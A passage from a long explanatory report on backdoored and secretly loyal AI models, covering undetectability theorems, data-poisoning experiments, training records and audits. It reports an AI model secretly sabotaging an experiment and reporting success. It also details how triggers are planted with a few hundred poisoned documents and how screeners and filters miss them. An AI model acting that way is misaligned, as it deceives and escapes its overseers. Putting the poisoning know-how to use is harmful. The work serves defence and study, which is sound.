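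The paper also considers adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Even if a future training method guaranteed models with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could produce a model that is indistinguishable from these by any efficient black-box test, but in which every input has an adversarial example. A certificate of robustness based only on querying the finished model would therefore be worthless against that trainer. The paper discusses remedies that do not require finding the backdoor, including verifying the training itself and adding random noise to inputs.

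### Reading every weight

The white-box theorem is more surprising but applies to far fewer models. It covers a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with a single hidden layer of m units:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ), summed over i = 1 to m.

The trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The shifts bᵢ are random too. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

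In the backdoored version, the trainer uses the customer's own data and follows the prescribed algorithm. He tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a faint regularity along a secret direction. A checker who has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers must decide whether those numbers came from a normal distribution. Any efficient method for doing this would solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Earlier work had shown that this problem is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In the newest encryption standards, cryptographers rely on such lattice problems being hard even for quantum computers.

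The theorem therefore assumes that the model uses random features, the attacker controls the random numbers, and the lattice problem is hard. Under those conditions, confirming that the trainer ran the right code on the right data does not rule out a backdoor unless the checker also knows where the randomness came from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result, under a different hardness assumption, for single-layer networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero.

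This backdoor has a practical weakness: the owner activates it by adding the same secret change to any input, so an observer who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain the key. A more serious weakness is that an outsider without the key can efficiently produce better adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make this criticism in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. A backdoor ought to let its owner do something that other people cannot, so they define its strength as the ratio of what the owner can achieve with the key to what an efficient outsider can achieve without it. For the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, the strength is below 1.

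Goldwasser and colleagues had argued the opposite, that their backdoor needs far smaller changes to the input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. If the criticism is right, the proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the secret is of no use to its owner. Outsiders could attack an honestly trained model just as easily, so a checker who missed the backdoor would not have missed any added danger.

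### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot find

The July 2026 paper supplies a white-box backdoor that does give its owner an advantage, and in networks with many layers. Its theorem covers models that turn a list of n whole numbers x into M(x) = g(Ax), where A is an m-by-n table of numbers, the first layer, and g stands for all the later layers. The network has to meet three constraints:

1. The entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution, and training leaves them unchanged. The first layer compresses, which means that m is smaller than n. For the bounds to be useful it must be much smaller.
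2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. For some positive α and β, the distance between g(u) and g(v) always lies between α and β times the distance between u and v. The ratio β/α is the distortion.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values 0 to 255 in an image.

The owner of the backdoor knows a list z of +1s and −1s for which Az is almost zero, so the model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, whatever x is. Unlike the loan backdoor, this one does not let the owner choose the model's answer. But if a system compares the model's outputs to decide whether two images match, the owner could make it report a false match.

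Bogdanov and colleagues proved two bounds, which hold up to constants and logarithmic factors:

- The total variation distance between honestly trained models and backdoored ones is at most about √(m/n).
- The strength of the backdoor is at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · distortion), provided that standard lattice problems are hard.

Total variation distance is the largest difference that any test can show between two sources of models. For n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is 0.01. If half of the models are backdoored, even a checker with unlimited computing power who reads every weight can be right at most 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

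Computational undetectability, as in the 2022 theorems, is weaker because it depends on an unproved assumption about what computers can do quickly. The evidence of the backdoor is in the weights, and a better algorithm might one day extract it. Statistical undetectability leaves almost no evidence to extract, because an honestly drawn table A almost certainly has lists like z already, though nobody can efficiently find one. A checker with unlimited time could find such a list by trying them all, but she still wouldn't know whether anyone had planted it. An honest trainer and a dishonest one can hand over the same model, and the only difference is that the dishonest one knows z.

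The second bound still depends on the assumption that lattice problems are hard to solve quickly. If someone found a fast way to solve them, outsiders could find the blind spots too, not just the owner.

A backdoored table still contains a little evidence of the backdoor, because the squares of its entries add up to slightly less than they should. The paper proves that an efficient test based on this sum gains an advantage of about √(m/n). No test can do much better, but the advantage disappears only as n/m grows. In the paper's demonstration, a network compressed images of 784 pixels (n) to 256 numbers (m), which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. At that size the formula gives little assurance that the backdoor is undetectable, and the paper leaves the exact distance between backdoored and clean tables for later work.

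For a table with n = 100 and m = 10, the owner's planted list gave an Az of length 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best of three methods available to an outsider got the length down only to 0.03. The theorem does not cover a backdoor this extreme, because honest tables contain nothing comparable and the two kinds of model are no longer statistically close. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that, even so, no efficient test could tell the two kinds apart, but they have not proved it.

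### Checking one input at a time

A checker does not always need a verdict on the whole model. She may only need to know whether the input that has just arrived is a trigger, so that she can stop the model from acting on it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender. It concerns a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, and it runs as follows:

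1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. She has the full description of the function and can draw further examples, and she must accept or reject.

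The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker's main handicap is that the trigger is random and he can't see it until he has committed to f. Without this rule, the defender may have no chance. Suppose the functions are alarms, each of which rings for exactly one code. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose the alarm that rings for that code as his "original" and an alarm that rings for some other code as his "backdoored" version. The defender can't tell which one she has, because in either case she receives an alarm that rings for one code, along with a different code for which it stays silent.

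With a random trigger, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer 1 if x is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never give 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. A class with VC dimension 1,000 can produce all 2^1,000 patterns of answers on some set of 1,000 inputs.

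Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve a confidence of

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

and no more, where Θ stands for a constant factor. Her defence becomes reliable when ε is small compared with 1/VC(F). So the rarer the attacker's changes are, the better she does, which is the reverse of what happens with random testing.

She draws about 1/(5ε) examples of the function's behaviour and uses them to predict what a function from this class should answer on the suspicious input. She repeats this with fresh examples, then takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the actual answer, she rejects. When the changes are rare, her examples seldom include them, so her predictions follow the original function. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a billion, the constants in the proof give her a failure rate of at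 most about 15 in a million, but each prediction uses about 200 million examples. If the VC dimension were also a billion, she could not reliably do better than chance.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. What a defender can do efficiently varies from one class to another:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes, if the changes are rare enough |
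| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time of one evaluation |
| Shallow logic circuits | Unknown |
| All logic circuits of moderate size | No, under two cryptographic assumptions |

"Moderate" here means that the size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance of reaching any particular answer forty questions deep is about one in a trillion, and a special case for one rare trigger has to be that deep. The defender therefore counts the questions on the input's path and rejects if there are too many. She doesn't need examples or have to learn the function. This is the clearest case where examining how a model reaches an answer does more than studying its behaviour.

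The negative result for circuits assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. The attacker can obfuscate a function whose answers look random, changing its answer only on the trigger. Even with the complete circuit and the trigger, the defender cannot do noticeably better than guess whether the attacker changed that answer.

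### How far this applies to language models

The black-box limit applies to language models almost unchanged, because the argument does not depend on what is inside the model and a prompt can be long enough to contain a signature. A company that offers a model only as a remote service could even check for the signature in ordinary code that runs alongside the model. Someone who can only send prompts would never see that code and could not rule it out with any number of tests.

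An attacker who can only poison training data cannot rely on this proof, because it requires the flawed model to match the original on every input without a signature, and training on examples does not ensure that. The poisoned model might respond to phrases that resemble the trigger, or behave slightly differently on unrelated requests. Black-box tests may therefore find such a backdoor, although no theorem guarantees that they will.

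The white-box theorems do not carry over to language models. The 2022 results require a single hidden layer of random numbers that training never changes, whereas developers train every layer of a typical language model. Goldwasser and colleagues called their construction a proof of concept and left open whether a backdoor in the starting values could survive further training. Language models meet one of the three constraints from 2026, since text consists of discrete symbols, but they break the other two. Their first layer is a learned table that assigns numbers to tokens, not a fixed random one. They break the constraint on distances because very different texts can lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next token. An ordinary classifier with ten categories would also have broken that constraint, so Bogdanov and colleagues used a different kind of image model in their demonstration.

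One earlier white-box construction, by Kalavasis and colleagues, covers language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues describe as still far from practical. In that proof, even the models without an inserted flaw must contain obfuscated circuits, so a checker who found such a circuit in a commercial model would already have reason to ask what it was for.

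The positive results also transfer poorly to real language models. A real attacker can choose his trigger rather than accept a random one. Language models produce long texts rather than a single 0 or 1, and a class of networks with billions of adjustable weights presumably has an enormous VC dimension. Neural networks can also implement any logic circuit, so if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence can work for all possible networks. A defence could still exist for the networks that ordinary training produces, as one does for decision trees.

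These theorems apply to secret loyalties only when the loyalties are narrow. The office assistant that obeys a minister after he enters a password has a key in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues. A financial adviser that looks in every conversation for a chance to recommend one bank has no such key, and it must act in ordinary conversations to be useful to the bank. Its failure rate therefore cannot be close to zero, and random tests will include examples. The difficulty is recognising that a recommendation is biased, which no result about hidden keys shows to be impossible.

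These proofs establish that some flaws in some models escape every efficient test. Auditing a language model can still be useful, because an attacker may well have used a cruder method that a test could detect. When the assumptions of an impossibility theorem do not hold, the theorem no longer rules out detection, but the checker still has to find a method that works.

### Image classifiers that people already use

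Part of that comfort came from the white-box proofs' use of artificial networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) reduced it by proving a white-box result for image classifiers already trained in the normal way. The result covers standard designs, including Vision Transformers, which are built much like language models.

The researchers first had to define a clean model. In a random-feature network, clean weights follow a known distribution, but nobody can write down a distribution for the weights of an ordinary trained model. They therefore took a clean model and added random noise to some of its weights. If the clean model scores its chosen category far enough above the others, the noisy copy classifies every input the same way, so it is clean too. They proved that no efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored model from these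 noisy copies, assuming that sparse PCA detection is hard. Sparse PCA detection is the problem of detecting that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

In experiments on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, the backdoor worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the design. Across nine combinations of design and dataset, three published detectors were right about 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

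The theorem doesn't exclude a test that separates both the backdoored model and the noisy copies from models fresh out of training. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector must accept a noisy copy, because the copy behaves exactly like a clean model. But a checker can still refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights, if she can recognise the noise and is willing to reject a harmless model sometimes.

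Lower accuracy may also reveal a backdoor. The backdoored models scored 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the clean ones. If noise alone changes no answers, the backdoor must have caused the loss, and someone who knew the clean model's score could notice it. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow ever wider, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it limits what the theorem guarantees for networks of the sizes tested.

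The proof covers changes to the last layers of an image classifier, which turn a summary of the image into a category. It does not extend to models that write text. The attacker also has to alter the weights after honest training has finished. A developer who can account for every copy of the weights between the end of training and release can therefore rule out this attack by an outsider without having to detect it in the model.

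## Checking the training data and the record of how the model was made

Tracking the weights after training can rule out later tampering, and the same reasoning applies to earlier stages. A developer makes a model in a finite number of steps, and anyone who plants a flaw has to alter at least one step or the material used in it. A checker who can examine every step and all the material doesn't need to guess what triggers the flaw.

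Someone checking a model needs a complete record of how it was made. They also have to assess the training data, because a developer can carry out every step correctly and still produce a backdoored model if somebody has poisoned the data.

### What the developer has to record

Nobody can reconstruct the history of a model from its weights, so the developer has to record it during training. In the order in which the items arise, the record should contain:

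1. **The data and their origin.** For a web page, this means the address and the date of collection. For text that a contractor wrote, it means the contractor, and for text that a model generated, the model. The developer also logs every filter and edit.
2. **The code**, including all settings and the versions of any borrowed software.
3. **The random seeds**, short numbers from which a computer generates the starting weights and the order of the examples.
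4. **The intermediate versions of the weights**, called checkpoints, with the model's error rate at each.
5. **The people** who could change any of these things, what they changed and who approved it.

The developer can protect the entries in the training record with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If the developer gives the hashes to an outsider during training, the outsider learns nothing about the data but can detect if the developer later substitutes a cleaner dataset.

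For a full record, Banerjee and Aarne would have developers save the weights before and after each training step, along with the batch of data, the seeds and the internal state of the training algorithm. They expect this to require too much storage. A model with 13 billion weights needs about 156 gigabytes per checkpoint if the developer stores each weight and two associated training values at four bytes each. Over 100,000 steps, that is 15.6 million gigabytes. Saving every thousandth step takes 15,600 gigabytes, and a checker with the seeds, code and data can recompute the steps in between.

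Some developers have published records of this kind. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models with the complete code, the checkpoints and the state of the training algorithm. Outside researchers have since resumed training a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from its halfway point to see what would have happened if someone had poisoned the data at that point.

The training record exposes crude tampering. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if someone adds random noise to the weights, the model's error rises sharply above that of the logged checkpoints. They also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite and requiring at least two people to approve any change to a dataset.

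### How little poisoned data is enough

Earlier experiments on poisoning generally assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

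The researchers planted a mild behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models wrote normally without it.

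The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or one token in about 620,000. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The larger model therefore learned the backdoor from a share about 22 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained as an assistant, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

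Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code than ones that produce gibberish. The pretrained models were also never fine-tuned as assistants. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

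Later training can remove much of a planted opinion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned text in public discussions to make models prefer one of two named entities. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, a model with 65 million weights chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Training it to follow instructions reduced the gap to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15% of the effect. The bias had no trigger, so instruction training could act on it directly. Such training might do less to weaken a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training examples.

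An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection, which is about 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-weight model. Anthropic is less alarmed, arguing that access to the dataset was always the attacker's main difficulty, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making that page longer. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen what to insert.

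According to Banerjee and Aarne, at least one outsider has inserted a flaw into an AI system through its training data. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Insiders can insert flaws more easily through the fine-tuning data, which come mostly from private sources. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check these data less thoroughly than text from the public web.

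### Screening the data with another model

Nobody can read billions of tokens, so developers use programs to screen them. Lamerton and Roger tried this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, where they trained models to be secretly loyal to a politician. Questioning the models rarely uncovered the loyalty. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated how concerning each conversation was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5, without being given a description of the loyalty.

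| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision is the proportion of flagged conversations that were really poisoned. The samples are so small that one correct flag out of three is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 6% to 79%, so the decline could be due to chance. But one would also expect a decline, because every sample had two false alarms, or roughly 2% of the clean conversations, while the number of poisoned conversations halved each time. A sample from the first mixture should contain about twelve poisoned conversations, so the screener probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them.

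Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a fine-tuning set small enough for people to follow up every alarm, but not for pretraining data. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-weight model's dataset contained about 260 million documents. A screener with a 2% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 5.2 million of them. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, an investigator would have to read about 21,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one.

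The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also easy to recognise, because the assistant in them encouraged political violence. The contract translator's training data might contain only fluent translations in which one clause is slightly too weak. A screener looking for disturbing content would have no reason to flag them.

A better filter forces an attacker to supply more poisoned documents, but the increase may not be enough to stop him. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, so an attacker needs 250,000 for 250 to survive. Assuming 1,150 tokens per document, they calculate that this is 0.00029% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. With the average of 1,680 tokens that Souly and colleagues report, the share is 0.00042%, which is still very small. The calculation also assumes that the filter never discards clean text and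 that the attacker can't tell what it will catch. If he knows how the filter works, he can write 250 documents that all pass.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret and divide the knowledge among several teams. They acknowledge that this slows the work and gives a great deal of power to the few people who have an overview. They also suggest occasionally planting known malicious samples. If the filter lets them through, somebody may have sabotaged it.

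Agreeing on a specific claim at the start also makes the training data easier to check. For the translator, a checker can retrieve every training document that mentions one of the twenty shipping firms and have a lawyer read a sample, without screening the rest. This only works if the examples that taught the behaviour mention the firm.

### When every example looks harmless

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to it. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers began to prefer owls as well. Searching the student's training data for owls would not have revealed the preference, because the data contained only numbers. The same method could also transmit harmful tendencies.

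*Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nature Asia notes that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees. The effect depends on the teacher and student models sharing a base model, so a developer is most exposed when it trains a model on text generated by that model or a closely related one.

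Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computing power by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. In their experiments on publicly available models, the student learned the teacher's preference best when this addition was of medium size, and not at all when they trained all the weights. The result also depended heavily on the system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, on numbers from a teacher that liked wolves, using a prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 0.9% with Qwen's standard prompt.

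This is evidence against the idea that traits pass easily from one model to another whenever developers train on generated text. It doesn't settle the question for OpenAI's models, on which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Because the prompt also acts as a trigger, a checker who tests a model without the system prompt its users will have may miss the trait entirely.

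Inductive backdoors exploit a model's ability to generalise. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it took on the murderous goals of that film's robot. The training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The model inferred both by combining the examples with what it had already learned about the films. A screener could therefore read every example correctly and still pass the whole dataset.

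Knowing how an attack works doesn't necessarily make it possible to find the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by Draganov and colleagues, a model acting as judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it had information about how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning, inductive backdoors or this attack in a dataset.

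Knowing where the data came from can still help a checker. If the record identifies the model that produced each set of numbers, she can exclude data from relatives of the model in training, or from a model she hasn't checked, even if the data look harmless. She can also ask why somebody added a particular set of film trivia, who chose it and whether the model needed it. The answers may give her reason to suspect a dataset, but she can't tell from them what the model has learned.

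### Proving that the training was honest

Once the checker has accepted the data and the code, she still has to know that the developer used them to make these weights. The most direct way to check this is to repeat the training and compare the result, much as Wheeler rebuilt the suspect compiler.

One obstacle is that processors round numbers during calculation and may add them up in a different order each time, so two honest runs can end with slightly different weights. If the checker tolerates small differences, a dishonest trainer may be able to hide a change within the tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, solved this by having the trainer calculate more precisely than necessary and record how he rounded the difficult cases, so that an auditor with a different type of processor could reproduce the training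 exactly. They demonstrated this on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, about a hundredth of the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

Repeating the whole training costs about as much as the original. Checkpoints let a checker recompute only some segments, but she may miss the ones the trainer tampered with. If she picks 10 of 100 segments at random and he tampered with one, she has a 10% chance of catching him. If he tampered with ten, her chance rises to about 67%. A trainer may not need ten, because the Pythia model learned the language-switching backdoor within a few hundred steps. Since further clean training weakens such backdoors, he would probably insert one near the end of training, so the checker should recompute the final segments in full.

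A zero-knowledge proof of training would spare the checker this work. The trainer produces a short file along with the weights, and the checker uses it to verify that the weights came from running the agreed procedure on a dataset whose hash she holds. She doesn't see the data or the weights, and a trainer who cheated has practically no chance of producing a valid file. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a system and tested it on an image classifier with 10 million weights (*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 0.13 seconds to verify, but the trainer needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years, and a model with 13 billion weights is over a thousand times larger.

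Both methods show only that certain data and code produced certain weights. A trainer can give a valid proof that he trained a model on poisoned data. Wheeler's test of compilers has the same limit. If the data are secret and the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker cannot look for poison herself, so someone she trusts has to examine the dataset that matches the hash in the proof.

### Who chooses the random numbers

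The trainer must not be free to choose the random numbers used in training either. In the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer tampers only with these numbers. A checker who repeats the training with the numbers the trainer supplies will reproduce the backdoor exactly and conclude that nothing is wrong.

A partial remedy is to require that all random numbers be generated from a short seed by a published method. The trainer can then no longer design the numbers freely, but he could still try many seeds and keep the one he likes best. The checker can prevent this by supplying the seed herself, but then the choice is hers, and the developer or another customer may not trust her with it.

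They can choose it jointly by flipping coins at a distance:

1. The trainer picks a long random number, keeps it secret and sends the checker its hash.
2. The checker picks a random number of the same length and announces it.
3. The trainer reveals his number, and the checker confirms that it matches the hash.
4. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the seed.

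If either the trainer or the checker chose his number at random, the seed is random too. Without the hash, the trainer could wait for the checker's number and then pick his own to produce any seed he wanted. He can still refuse to reveal his number in step 3 if he dislikes the outcome, so the checker should treat a refusal as a failed check.

The proofs about tampered randomness don't apply to ordinary language models, but the seed still matters because it usually determines the order of the training examples. In the Pythia experiments, the arrangement of the poisoned examples affected how quickly the backdoor faded during later training. Souly and colleagues had too few cases to say which arrangements make a backdoor last longest. Joint coin-flipping takes almost no effort, so a developer has little reason to refuse it.

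### What a signature on the weights shows

After training, the developer can hash the weights file and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, and a valid one shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Signing protects customers against a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints the most promising defence against this attack. They would sign every version along with its data sources, settings and test results, so that others can later trace the model from one stage to the next.

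A developer's signature on a model file doesn't show that the model is sound. Signing would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, because the person using the name Jia Tan was authorised to sign releases. A signature also doesn't show how the file was made unless the developer can link the file to a training record. If an employee poisons the data before training, the company will still sign the resulting model in good faith.

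A customer who downloads the weights can check the signature on her own computer, but one who uses the model over the internet never sees the file and has to trust the company about which weights are running. Banerjee and Aarne propose regular checks that the running model matches the approved hash, ideally by hardware that the operator cannot override. Even then, somebody could change the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an altered prompt could contain the password for a backdoor, so that every user would trigger the backdoor without knowing. The developer should therefore sign the prompt too.

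### When the developer is the suspect

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the developer is the victim and has every reason to keep an honest record. But if the developer's owner ordered the flaw, he can also order false entries. Deposited hashes only prevent him from rewriting the record later, so they don't help if the entries were false from the start.

Repeating the training limits what a developer who poisoned the data can lie about. If the developer declares the poisoned examples, an auditor can find them in the dataset. If the developer leaves them out, training on the declared data will not produce the released weights. The developer can avoid detection only if the auditor cannot repeat the training, cannot read the data or cannot recognise the poisoned examples. For large commercial models, all three obstacles are currently realistic.

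An outside auditor would need access to the dataset, the code and the checkpoints. Developers regard these as trade secrets, and the data may contain private or copyrighted material. Keeping a filter secret protects it from attackers but also prevents outsiders from evaluating it. An auditor could work on the developer's premises and take away only her conclusions, but someone would need the power to require this, and that person or body may also favour some parties over others.

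Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman make this argument about the United States in a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They accept that federal agencies have good reason to look for models that are loyal to a foreign state or to an AI company. But every institution now able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch, which has no incentive to look for loyalty to itself. It can also encourage such loyalty. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department can bring competition cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that no one would need to order a company to bias its model, since it might do so in advance to win approval or a contract.

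One proposal is to create a technical team under Congress with legal authority to test the models that the government uses. Under the proposal, independent researchers would audit the commercial versions, which many officials use anyway, until that team exists. These audits would not cover a version built specially for the military.

The argument about incentives holds even if nobody has planted such a loyalty, and Dillingham and colleagues offer no evidence that anyone has. It is a reason to separate the evaluator from anyone who might benefit from one. Congress is a better place for the evaluator than the executive branch in that respect, but the president's party may control it, and its members may have their own preferences about what a model tells voters. Dillingham and colleagues are also too optimistic when they say that companies could resist pressure by replying that an audit would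 expose any hidden objective. They mention an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the weights and the training data. An evaluator allowed only to question the models could give false assurance.

The EU's AI Act goes some way towards requiring a record of how a model was made. Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document how they trained a model, including where the data came from and how they filtered it, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. For the most capable models, the Act also requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity measures. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code.

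None of these provisions mentions secret loyalties. The Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, do mention data poisoning and model poisoning. But those rules deal with interference by "unauthorised third parties", so they are not aimed at a bias that the developer's owner ordered. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include the backdoored drone.

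California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. This might help a customer avoid a dishonest auditor, but it doesn't oblige an auditor to search for hidden behaviour or a developer to open its training record. A customer who wants either has to negotiate for it in the contract. A large government department may be able to do this, but a small translation agency probably won't.

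## Testing the model from outside

A small translation agency may never see the training record of its translation model, but it can send the model a contract and read the result. Most customers have only this black-box access. It allows several kinds of test, from a single typed question to thousands of automated conversations, although some tests need more control over the text than an ordinary chat service gives.

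### Asking the model, and starting its answer

The easiest test is to ask the model whom it is secretly loyal to, when the loyalty takes effect and what the model then does. This can work because models can sometimes describe behaviour they learned in training. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) mentions an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models described their own code as insecure. But whoever planted a loyalty can also train the model to deny it, and a model without one may invent one in response to a leading question.

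Specific questions about recent events can work better. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to run an experiment it had objected to. The model secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that the experiment did nothing, and reported success. When the fictional project leader asked whether the run had used the approved file, the model described what it had done. But someone looking for a secret loyalty usually doesn't know which event to ask about.

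A checker can also write the beginning of the model's reply, a technique known as prefilling. She might write "My loyalty is to" and let the model finish the sentence. Since the model computes each token from all the text before it, a half-written confession makes the rest of the confession more probable. Refusals also tend to come in the first few words, which she has already written. She can also start what looks like a private notepad and let the model fill in its plans.

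In Li and colleagues' experiments, prefilling, or writing the start of the model's reply, drew every detail of a hidden objective from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story, it mentioned that story in at least 97% of interrogations, and the share of true details fell by 40 to 48% in three of the four tasks. A model with no hidden loyalty will also supply a name if the prefilled sentence calls for one. Many leading models no longer accept prefilled replies.

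A checker can also let a language model continue past its own reply, so that it writes the user's next message and then answers it. If the model learned its backdoor from conversations in which users supplied the trigger, it may write the trigger itself, so the checker doesn't have to guess it. This won't help if training adjusted only the assistant's replies, because such training doesn't directly teach the model to write triggering messages.

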